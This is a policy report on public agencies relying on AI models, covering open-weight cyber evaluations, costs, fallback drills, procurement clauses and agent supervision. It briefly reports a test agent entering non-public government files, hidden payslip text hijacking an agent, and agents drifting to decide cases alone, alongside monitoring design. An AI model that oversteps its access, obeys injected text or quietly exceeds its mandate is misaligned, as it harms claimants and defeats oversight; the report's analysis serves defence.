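*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Testers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The testers also ran it ten times on a simulated company network, using the same 32-step attack that American and British testers used elsewhere, and it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of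 2025.

Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested it in July, before its weights were public:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 |
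| Score for exploiting known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers switched off the American models' safety filters to see the most they could do, so ordinary customers would get less from them. The simulated network also had no defenders. Even so, the gap is large. Kimi K3 got more than halfway on average but finished only once.

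Neither institute claims that these results apply to other work, and a benefits agent does not need to break into a browser. But GLM-5.2's larger lag on the long attack might concern the agency, depending on its cause. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they failed to keep track of a long plan. Only the second problem could affect benefit claims. The agency can test for it by running the open-weight model on its own past claims. If the model does well on single steps but badly on whole claims, the orchestration software can give it one step at a time and check each result before continuing.

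It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The lag fell on the British cyber tests but rose slightly between Epoch AI's two estimates. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla measured a gap of 8 percentage points in January 2024, almost none in February 2025 and 3.3 in July 2026. An agency should therefore avoid a plan that works only if open-weight models keep catching up.

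### What each option costs to run

Suppliers of hosted models charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose the benefits agent uses 100,000 tokens per claim, or two billion a month. The table uses AISI's calculation of what 100 million tokens of agent work cost in mid-2026 at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | 100 million tokens | The agency's month | Each claim |
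|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $1,700 | 8.5 cents |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $920 | 4.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $24 | 0.1 cents |

Tokens that a model reads and tokens that it writes have different prices, so processing benefit claims might cost somewhat more or less than running simulated attacks. A model with a lower price per token can also use more tokens to do the same job. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, still a 45-fold difference.

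These savings should not influence the agency much. Even the most expensive model in the table costs less than one engineer's salary, and the agency already pays for 4,200 hours of caseworkers' time a month. The low prices for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are also for access hosted by their Chinese developers. To get those prices, the agency would have to send every claim to a company in China and give up the main advantage of open weights.

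Running the weights at home costs more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip including its share of the equipment. At that price, the 64 chips for Kimi K3 would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, though a small buyer might pay more. Spread over an assumed four years, this comes to $40,000 to $67,000 a month, before electricity and engineers. That is $2.00 to $3.30 for each of the 20,000 claims, compared with 8.5 cents for the closed hosted model.

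If 24 to 39 agencies of the same size shared the machines, and the machines could handle the combined workload, the hardware would cost each agency no more than hosted access to Opus. This is a good argument for a shared government facility. A single agency could instead run a smaller model on eight chips. This would add only 25 to 42 cents to the cost of each claim, but the agency would first have to test how many claims the model could handle.

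Mozilla's survey suggests that the work of running a model deters more organisations than the model's quality does. Business Standard reports that 73 per cent of large companies had adopted closed models and 57 per cent open ones. An organisation that hosts its own model becomes responsible for infrastructure, security, updates and legal compliance. Governments often struggle to hire people for this work, so the requirements in the staff column of the first table may rule out an option the budget would allow.

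### National models in Switzerland, India and the UAE

Switzerland's Apertus shows how much of a model's development a small country can control. Its developers trained it from scratch after the country's public supercomputer, Alps, became available. They used only public data and published the whole development process, so auditors can examine the training records. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and took about six million chip-hours to train.

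Lu and colleagues list two other models whose training cost about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the final run for Apertus, which used American chips, would have cost about $12 million. They also cite an estimate that all the computing for a model's development costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, which would bring the total for Apertus to between $14 million and $48 million, not counting salaries.

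No rule requires the Swiss government to use Apertus for everything. Lu and colleagues say that it exists alongside commercial and open-weight models, which handle much of the general work. Singapore's national SEA-LION models also exist alongside such models, and the team behind them stopped training from scratch after the first version. For one later version, they adapted a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta in about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus took. Adapting a model takes less compute than training from scratch, but it preserves more of the foreign developer's choices in the weights.

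India has focused more on using models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Sarvam, a government-supported family of models trained on Indian languages, is used in health and education. India still depends on foreign money and chips. For example, the UAE paid for a supercomputer that runs on American hardware.

The UAE has spent far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that it has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and its Technology Innovation Institute developed the Falcon family of open-weight models. But the institute trained them on American chips, and the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get more. Woodward and Rogoyski name no public service that runs on Falcon. The government's FedAI platform still has several American partners, so having its own models has not freed it from foreign suppliers.

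Neither paper reports how many officials use any of these models or how many cases the models handle, so it is hard to judge the models as public services. A ministry considering a national model should ask the model's developers for the number of regular users and for results on the ministry's own work, because a high score on a general test is weak evidence of either.

### Whether to wait for a national model

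The strongest reason to train a national model is that foreign companies may never serve some people well. When the SEA-LION team began work on Lao and Khmer, there were no good tests in those languages, so the team wrote its own. It also conducted field interviews to collect some of the missing knowledge, such as how rural farming works. A company that sells worldwide has little commercial reason to do this work.

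Lu and colleagues add that a country which delays building may find it harder to start later, because teams learn from practice and failure. They call this "capability debt". Training a model is difficult to learn from books. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A government without this experience could waste a lot of money on its first attempt.

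Others argue that countries lose more by using AI slowly than by depending on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, for the view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy the AI already available. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly argues that AI brings national advantages only when people adopt it widely, and warns that too much emphasis on research can hinder this. Home-built systems can also fail. New York City's legal chatbot cost over $600,000 to build, and the city shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

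Suppose the benefits agency keeps processing claims by hand for a year while it waits for a national model. It needs 10,000 caseworker hours a month instead of the 4,200 it has now, or 69,600 extra hours over the year. If it uses the foreign model and loses it for 19 days, processing the 7,350 waiting claims by hand takes about 3,675 hours. Waiting therefore takes about 19 times as many extra hours as the outage.

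Adoption comes out ahead on staff hours, but that measure leaves out the claimants. An agency that adopted the foreign model would leave 7,350 people without a decision during the outage, whereas an agency that waited would have 72 caseworkers and no queue. Someone who counts the people waiting for money may therefore not favour adoption.

A fallback model makes the choice easier, because the agency can adopt a foreign model now and still protect most claimants. National models are also more realistic as fallbacks, since a model that is a year behind the best may be good enough to handle benefit claims for a few weeks even if it is a poor first choice. Foreign open models are candidates too. Chatham House considers them "significantly better" for middle powers than foreign closed ones, though still a form of dependence.

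### Preparing a fallback model

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve at home. A second hosted model is the quickest backup to prepare, but the benefits agency should not choose another American one, because a single US order could stop both.

The agency should store the reserve model's weights itself, because the websites that distribute them could also become unavailable. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A technology trade association objected that a model running on a customer's own computers is less risky than one operated by a foreign company. If the United States imposed the limits anyway, an agency that ran a Chinese model through an American cloud company might lose access to it, while an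 agency with its own copy and computers could keep using it.

The agency also needs to read the licence. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, which lets others run the model on their own infrastructure. A lawyer should check the other terms before the agency makes plans that depend on the model.

The only way to know whether all this works is to practise. A switching drill has five parts:

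1. **Retained weights.** Store the weights, the software that runs them and the licence on machines the state controls. During the drill, load the model from this store with the internet connection off.
2. **Reserved computers.** Secure enough chips for a full day's work. The agency's 667 claims a day produce about 6,000 prompts, and a model that answers one prompt quickly may be far too slow with hundreds waiting. The chips can do less urgent work, such as translating archives, until the agency needs them.
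3. **A fixed test set.** Use the same 300 past claims each time, with answers that caseworkers have already agreed on, so that the results are comparable. Keep some other claims back, in case engineers adjust the system to suit the familiar ones.
4. **Adapted prompts.** Models can respond differently to the same instructions and may format their commands differently. Keep a set of instructions written for the fallback model, and update it whenever the main set changes.
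5. **A measured recovery time.** Start the clock when someone cuts off the main model, preferably without telling the engineers in advance. Stop it when the fallback has passed the test and is processing claims at the planned rate.

The drill should run on a copy of the system that cannot send letters or make payments. Suppose the agency takes one day to notice the failure and decide to switch, one to load the model, one to connect it to the registers, and two to run and check the test claims, for a total of five days. If the decision instead takes longest, the agency can name an official in advance who may order the switch without anyone else's approval.

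Lu and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which events will make them reconsider their choice, such as a price rise, a new law or a big improvement in open models. Those events should also prompt a new drill, as should the retirement of a model version, which Lu and colleagues say often happens a few months to a year after release.

### How long the queue lasts after a switch

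Suppose the drill shows the fallback model can handle 85 per cent of new claims. The agency must know which claims the model gets wrong. If they are the ones with handwritten forms and foreign pensions, the software can send those straight to caseworkers. If the errors follow no pattern, the model would be unfit to use, because it would make 3,000 mistakes a month that nobody could pick out.

During the five days without a model, about 3,330 claims arrive (20,000 × 5 ÷ 30). The 30 caseworkers process 1,400 by hand, leaving a backlog of about 1,930. Once the fallback is running, it handles 567 of each day's 667 new claims, and the other 100 go to caseworkers. The caseworkers can process 280 claims a day, so they have time for 180 from the backlog. At that rate, clearing it takes about 11 days.

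| Days to switch | Claims waiting | Days to clear at 70% | Days to clear at 85% | Days to clear at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 24 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 3,870 | 48 | 21 | 16 |

The queue stays below the limit of 2,900 claims the agency had set if the switch takes five days, but not if it takes ten, however good the fallback is. If the fallback handled less than 58 per cent of new claims, the queue would never shrink. The test result is also uncertain, because 85 per cent on 300 claims is consistent with a true figure of about 81 to 89 per cent.

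The 11-day figure is too optimistic because it is based on caseworkers spending all their time on claims the fallback cannot handle. Under the permission plan, they also decide refusals, settle discrepancies and approve certain actions, which takes an average of 9.9 minutes for each claim that goes through the agent. For the 17,000 claims the fallback handles in a month, that is 2,805 hours. The other 3,000 take 1,500 hours by hand. The total of 4,305 hours is slightly more than the 4,200 available, so the queue would grow very slowly instead of shrinking.

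The agency would do better to borrow staff than to drop some of the caseworkers' decisions and approvals to save time. Dropping them would remove safeguards just as an unfamiliar model started work. If the fallback model also worked through the queue, nine extra trained caseworkers would be enough to clear it in 11 days. They could be former caseworkers who now work in other departments and take part in each drill to stay in practice. The queue would be gone 16 days after the main model failed, which is three days less than users waited to get Fable 5 back in the June suspension.

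## Writing the purchase rules and the contract

An agency's ability to switch models in time depends partly on its old supplier. The agency needs warning before the supplier retires a version, copies of its own records and time to run its tests, and the supplier has little reason to grant these once the contract is signed. Purchasing rules also limit what an agency may ask for and, in some countries, which models it may buy.

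### What American agencies must require

Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general American rules. One of them, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, makes it federal policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. The memorandum sets no quota and does not ban foreign models.

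M-25-22 requires every AI contract to cover data ownership, privacy, regular testing by the agency and protection against being locked in to one supplier. It recommends, but does not require, two other terms that would matter a great deal to the benefits agency. One makes the supplier return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, and the other makes the supplier give notice before adding new AI features.

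The second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), implements an executive order against ideological bias in language models. Buyers must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides, and a way to report biased or untruthful answers. They may also ask what training took place outside the United States and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The memorandum advises buyers not to demand the model's weights. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

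Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. M-25-22 partly offsets the first weakness, because agencies that run independent tests must use their own data and should keep it from the supplier. The second criticism is harder to answer, because agencies have to add the new terms to an existing contract only where practicable, and can wait until they extend it.

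Neither memorandum applies to national security systems. Those come under separate policies, including National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has turned these policies into a contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text may change.

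GSA published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a second draft, which had changed a good deal, in June.

| | March draft | June draft | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models | Banned, including foreign components | Maximise use of models from American companies free of foreign control | Maximise use of American systems protected from foreign control and forced disclosure |
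| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate clauses for four kinds of company | Clause passes to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The original ban would have been hard to obey because American developers use open-source software written abroad. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft allowed such components if they posed no security risk and brought no foreign control.

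Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes the training code and data as well as the weights. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that models with only their weights published do not get this exception. The exception probably excludes most leading Chinese open-weight models, but Switzerland's Apertus might qualify.

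Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. Agencies elsewhere could copy this term, and American suppliers would then have to disclose changes such as Anthropic's tightening of a safety filter in June 2026, before Washington lifted its controls. Copying the preference for domestic systems would have a larger effect. Any service subject to the CLOUD Act, including nearly every leading closed model, would score badly on protection from forced disclosure.

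### European clauses, trade rules and bans on DeepSeek

The European Union has voluntary model contract clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025 by a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits, and a lighter version covers the rest. Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and accept audits. Buyers have to add their own terms on payment and liability. They also need to add protection against the system being shut off from abroad, because the clauses follow the AI Act, which deals mainly with safety and people's rights.

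The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add sovereignty requirements, but it is not yet law. Trade agreements also limit how far a buyer can favour its own country's suppliers. The EU, the United States and Japan belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, but China does not. For contracts the agreement covers, a European agency generally has to treat an American bidder like a European one, with exceptions for matters such as essential security. The agency is therefore usually on firmer legal ground if it requires a result rather than a supplier of a particular nationality. For example, it could require that it be able to replace within a week anything an outsider can stop.

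Some governments have banned a single developer's products. In early 2025 Taiwan told public agencies not to use DeepSeek, and Australia ordered its departments to remove the company's products, apps and web services from government systems. The Czech Republic followed in July 2025, but its cybersecurity agency exempted open DeepSeek models that run locally and have no contact with the company's servers. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is that data will reach China, but it doesn't address slant or backdoors introduced in training.

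A ban on one developer, such as DeepSeek, is simple to explain and easy to enforce on official phones. It is much harder to enforce against a contractor that adapts a DeepSeek model and sells it under another name. A buyer can address this by requiring every bidder to disclose its product's base model. The ban also leaves out other developers subject to the same Chinese laws, which a buyer can address by writing criteria that apply to all developers.

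### Who has to accept the terms

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. Suppose the benefits agency buys the whole system from its local contractor, which buys access to the model. The contractor can promise that a version will stay available, but only the developer can keep it running. OMB notes in M-26-04 that what a buyer can learn or change through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

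*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that GSA's June draft tried to cover everyone in the supply chain, including developers with no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for open-weight models. A developer that has published its weights often has no contract with the people who use them, so nobody can pass a duty on to it. Nvidia's head of external affairs argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes this approach. It suits an open-weight model running on the contractor's own machines, where the developer never sees a claim. For a hosted model, the contractor still needs the developer's agreement, and the agency should see that agreement before signing the contract.

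The agency has very little bargaining power. At the earlier prices, it pays at most $1,700 a month for its model, or $20,400 a year, and no large developer will rewrite its terms for that. A national purchasing body that negotiates for every ministry has a better chance of changing them. But even GSA, which buys for the US federal government, dropped several demands after the industry objected.

### Version pinning and notice of changes

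Version pinning is a supplier's commitment not to change the customer's model version without the customer's agreement. It ensures that the trial results still apply to the model in use. This commitment may be easier to get with a dedicated copy of the model, which Lu and colleagues consider more stable.

The version pin should cover the model's weights, its safety filters and the hidden instructions that accompany every prompt. A pinned version keeps its known security flaws, so the contract should allow urgent fixes, with same-day notice and the right to retest.

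GSA's clause instead requires the contractor to give 30 days' notice of a material change, such as a replacement model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The benefits agency needs six weeks to adapt to and test a newer version, 12 days longer than the notice period. If it stopped the agent for those 12 days, about 4,640 claims would pile up, well over its limit of 2,900.

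When a developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency. That would cut a 60-day notice period to about 53 days, but the agency needs 18 weeks (126 days) to change suppliers. A notice period of 26 weeks would cover the change and leave eight weeks for delays.

If a change makes the model more biased or less reliable, the contractor has seven days to report it. The benefits agent would handle about 4,700 claims in that time. The contractor also judges whether the change is serious enough to report. A better definition of a reportable change would cover any change to the weights, filters, hidden instructions or settings, whatever the contractor thinks of its effect. A dishonest or careless contractor might still not report a change, so the agency should keep rerunning past claims every day.

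The March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer a major new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days. The benefits agency should require this overlap, because it needs to run both versions on the same claims and compare their decisions.

### Logs, tests and use of data

GSA's clause requires an agent to provide a summary of the steps it records, which the government can retrieve through an audit trail. It does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The March draft counted logs as government data, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* notes that the final definition of the model's outputs excludes logs and metadata, so an American agency cannot assume it owns the logs or metadata.

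The benefits agency can avoid this dispute by having the orchestration software write its own log on a public server. For every step, the log should record the model version, the text sent and received, the tools used, any block by a filter and the caseworker's decision. This log cannot show what happens inside the supplier's systems, including who reads a claim there. To cover this, the agency could copy a term from the March draft that required suppliers to record each time one of their staff saw government data and to show the buyer that record.

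Audit rights should give the agency the time and access to run its own tests. M-25-22 suggests checks quarterly or twice a year, and prevents suppliers from barring an agency from sharing the results internally. A benefits agency should also ask for the right to share them with auditors, courts and claimants, who may need to see them. A supplier may still refuse to reveal trade secrets, as GSA's June draft expressly allowed.

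M-25-22 requires a permanent ban on training commercial models with an agency's non-public data unless the agency consents. Compliance is difficult to check because the agency can hardly tell from a model's answers whether its data was used in training. A short retention period helps, because a supplier cannot later train on files it has deleted.

The supplier might also infer government plans from patterns of use, such as a sudden rise in questions about a benefit that ministers plan to change. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a newly defined term, "government usage context", for records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works. The agency could extend its ban on training to this information, and forbid the supplier to use it for sales or share it with others.

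### Incidents and help with leaving

GSA's contractors must report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it. They must then send daily updates until the incident is over and keep the evidence for 90 days. The benefits agent handles 2,000 claims in 72 hours, so the agency should ask for reports within 24 hours. The developer may also discover an incident days before the contractor hears about it, so the contract should count the time from when any company in the supply chain finds out.

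A security clause may not cover faults that matter to claimants as much as a breach does. An agent could exceed its permissions or pay hundreds of people the wrong amount without any outsider breaking in. The agency should list such events by name.

GSA's clause requires exports in open or standard formats and bars restrictions that seriously hinder an agency from moving to another supplier. The contractor must then delete the government's data and any custom work, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This could destroy work the agency still needs. If the contractor fine-tuned an open-weight model on past claims, the agency should test its own copy before anyone deletes the original. If the model is closed, the supplier probably won't hand over the fine-tuned version, so the agency would lose that work anyway. Local knowledge is safer in written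 instructions and a database, which another model can use.

Helping a customer switch suppliers costs the old supplier money just as it loses that customer, so the contract should fix the price of that help in advance and require the supplier to keep the service running during the move. Compensation is a poor substitute for these terms because GSA caps what a contractor owes for shutting a system down after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the order. On a one-year order for the benefits agency's model access, that would be $5,100.

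### Weights held by a third party

Software buyers sometimes arrange for a neutral company to hold a program's source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. This is called escrow, and an agency could ask for the same with a closed model's weights. The deposit would also need to include the software that runs the weights, a licence to use them, and tested instructions for running the model, and the agency would need enough chips to run it.

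Escrow could protect a government well if the developer became insolvent or retired a version. Few developers of leading models are likely to agree to it, because the weights are their most valuable asset and a leak could not be undone. Export law is also an obstacle, because an American developer might need a licence to deposit weights abroad. If the deposit stayed in the United States, an order that stopped the service could also stop the release of the weights.

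### Why a supplier's government can override the contract

A contract between the agency and the supplier does not bind the supplier's government. Most contracts excuse a company from doing what has become illegal, and courts in many countries would excuse it even without such a clause. Even if the agency removed that excuse, a supplier whose managers faced prosecution at home for honoring the contract would rather breach it.

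The agency could then claim money, but not much. A refund for 19 days without the model would be about $1,080, while the claims left waiting after such an outage would take 3,675 caseworker hours to process by hand. A supplier that earns $20,400 a year from the agency won't accept liability for costs on that scale.

A clause on government orders can still be useful. It can require the supplier to tell the agency about any order at once, unless the law forbids it, and to contest orders that appear unlawful. It can also require the supplier to include the agency in any application for a licence or exemption. In June 2026, American "trusted partners" regained access to Mythos before anyone else, and a foreign agency would want its supplier to request the same treatment for it.

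Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. A promise between governments at least involves the government that can order access cut off. But that government could still break it in an emergency, and an agency abroad would have little means of enforcing it, so the agency needs its fallback model whatever the contract says.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

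Suppliers' usage policies also restrict what customers may do with the service. In early 2026 such restrictions led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or in weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The department demanded the right to "any lawful use".

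24 Канал reports that Anthropic did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, but considered today's models too unreliable to run fully autonomous ones. On surveillance, it argued that a model can combine scattered, individually harmless data, such as movements and browsing history, into an almost complete picture of someone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

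When Anthropic held to its restrictions, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and began a phased withdrawal with possible exceptions for critical work. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

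The Pentagon has the better argument about who should set military policy, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. Anthropic has the better argument about reliability, because a model may not do a lawful task well. A customer can also choose another supplier. OpenAI published its own limits in early March, and by mid-March it had a new contract to supply models to government and defence bodies through AWS.

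The dispute affected civilian purchasing too. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released its March draft soon after the government's break with Anthropic. That draft gave agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a model from refusing work because of its supplier's policies. The June draft dropped the broad licence and limited use to the purposes of each contract.

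This was a dispute between a government and a domestic supplier, and the government ended the relationship, so it is not an example of a foreign company cutting off a customer. A foreign agency would also have less leverage than the Pentagon, because it could not threaten the supplier's business in its home country. But usage policies generally apply to foreign customers too, and the supplier decides what they mean.

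OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. The benefits agency's plan leaves 13,200 full grants a month that nobody reads. If its supplier had a similar rule, the plan could break the contract even where national law allows it. The agency should describe each use in an annex and have the developer confirm in writing that its policy permits it.

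Ukraine responded to the dispute mainly through the design of its systems. Danylo Tsvok told 24 Канал that his ministry builds its services so that it can quickly replace one AI technology with another. An agency that can switch quickly loses less if a supplier changes its policy. The ministry also wants transparent contracts and independent audits.

### A clause set for the benefits agency

The right-hand column shows what the agency can fall back on if the supplier does not keep its promise.

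| Subject | What the supplier promises | The agency's own protection |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Keeps the tested version, filters and settings until the agency accepts new ones, or for 26 weeks after notice of retirement | Fallback model |
| Changes | Gives 60 days' notice of any change, with both versions available for the last 30; urgent security fixes need only same-day notice | Daily reruns of past claims |
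| Logs | Records each time its staff see a claim, and shares the record | Own log of every step |
| Tests | Allows tests each quarter and after any change, and lets the agency publish the results | Test claims kept secret from the supplier |
| Data | Does not train on claims or patterns of use, and deletes text once it has processed it | Software that removes names before sending |
| Incidents | Reports within 24 hours of discovery by any company in the chain, including wrong payments and breaches of permission | Caseworkers' checks of full grants |
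| Permitted uses | Confirms the listed uses, and applies no stricter policy during the contract | Fallback model from a supplier with different terms |
| Government orders | Tells the agency at once if the law allows, contests unlawful orders and seeks an exemption | Fallback model under another jurisdiction |
| Exit | Continues the service for 26 weeks at the same price, and deletes data only after the agency has tested its copy | Instructions and records in open formats |

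The set leaves out escrow, because the agency can store an open-weight fallback model without anyone's consent. If the supplier rejects some of the terms, the agency should hold out longest for the confirmed uses and the 26 weeks' notice. Without confirmed uses, the supplier could treat the agent's ordinary work as a breach. Without the notice, the agency might have to rely on its fallback model for months while it bought a replacement.

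## Supervising agents that act on government systems

Contract terms bind only the supplier, so once the benefits agent is handling real claims, the agency's own staff have to notice when it goes wrong, stop it and tell the people affected. Governments also have to deal with agents they didn't deploy. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing got into non-public files behind an Australian government website, and the government heard about it only in September. An agency can restrict its own agent, record what it does and switch it off, but it can't do any of this to a foreign company's agent that reaches its systems over the internet.

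### An identity and a mandate for each agent

If the agent logs in to the population register with a caseworker's account, the register shows only the caseworker's name, so nobody can tell later which of the two opened a file. McMullen, whose company sells control software for agents, recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or institution that answers for it. A separate identity also lets the agency give the agent fewer rights than its staff have. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, would not want to give an agent the same rights he has.

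The agent's identity needs a mandate that states who authorised the agent, for which task, within what limits and until what date. The registers and the payment system check the mandate at every action, and an official can withdraw it everywhere at once from one place. An expiry date is useful because someone has to decide at that point whether the agent still needs its access.

The benefits agency could go further and split the agent's work among four identities, with limits that follow the agency's existing permission table.

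| Identity | Steps | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Open the records of people with a current claim, and change nothing |
| Writer | 4, 7 and 9 | Draft decisions, and send letters to the registered address or one that a caseworker has approved |
| Decider | 8 | Record full grants only |
| Payer | 10 | Order a payment that matches a recorded decision, to a known account or one that a caseworker has approved |

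If hidden text in a payslip hijacked the reader, the reader could not order a payment, but it could still pass a false income figure to the other three. The split therefore limits the damage from an attack but does not prevent one. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet recommends a similar division of tasks in MeriTalk's report. He also wants the controls outside the model, because "you can't expect the model to protect itself".

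The FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes that every agent come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the networks and data it can reach, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and what it can do without approval. An official would have to approve any addition. The statement would help a benefits agency most after launch, when a contractor asks for one more permission to fix a small problem and nobody reviews all the agent's permissions together.

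### The Emirati control tower

The UAE has chosen to supervise its federal AI agents from one place. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October 2026 that the government had already built its "control tower", according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). Every federal agent must connect to it. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that the system logs each action and "thought", and that AI systems and people continuously audit the logs.

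A central log can show patterns that no single ministry would see, such as the same fault appearing in several services after a model update. It also contains far more text than people can read. The benefits agent alone takes 200,000 steps a month, and checking each for ten seconds would take a person about 556 hours. AI auditors can check that many steps, but one that runs on the same model as the agent may overlook the same problems the agent does. The logged "thoughts" are also uncertain evidence of why an agent acted.

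*Governing AI That Acts, Part 2*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, argues that audits of individual actions do not reveal gradual drift in an agent's behaviour, so someone has to track patterns over time. For example, the benefits agent normally refers a discrepancy to a caseworker in 3,000 of 20,000 claims, or 15 per cent. If that fell to 10 per cent while the claims stayed much the same, the agent might have started to settle discrepancies by itself, even though each log entry could look reasonable.

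The benefits agency already plans to keep its own log on a public server. McMullen would add a digital signature to each entry, so that an auditor can detect later changes without trusting the agent or its supplier. The contractor's engineers should not have access to the signing key, because they might otherwise be able to alter the records of their own mistakes.

Al Olama also said that about 70 per cent of government services could tolerate some use of AI, but that the risk in the other 30 per cent was too high. He called agent decisions that would affect someone's livelihood "a red line". Taken literally, that would bar the benefits agent from deciding any claim, even to grant it in full, because a family may struggle to repay money it received by mistake.

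These are a minister's descriptions of his own system. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country has no democratic checks and limited press freedom, so outsiders have little chance of finding out how often the auditors stop an agent. The workload will also grow soon. According to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026), the public will be able to use an assistant called Mira from March 2027.

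### Whether people who approve decisions catch errors

Many rules for agents assume that a person who approves a decision will notice if it is wrong. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than is justified. Mondaq's commentary argues that this bias is a predictable response to a system that is usually right. If 99.7 per cent of the benefits agent's requests are correct and a caseworker spends three minutes on each, the caseworker will see one error in about 17 hours of approving, after 332 requests that gave no reason to object.

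Experiments have found this bias. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed problems it did not flag and sometimes followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

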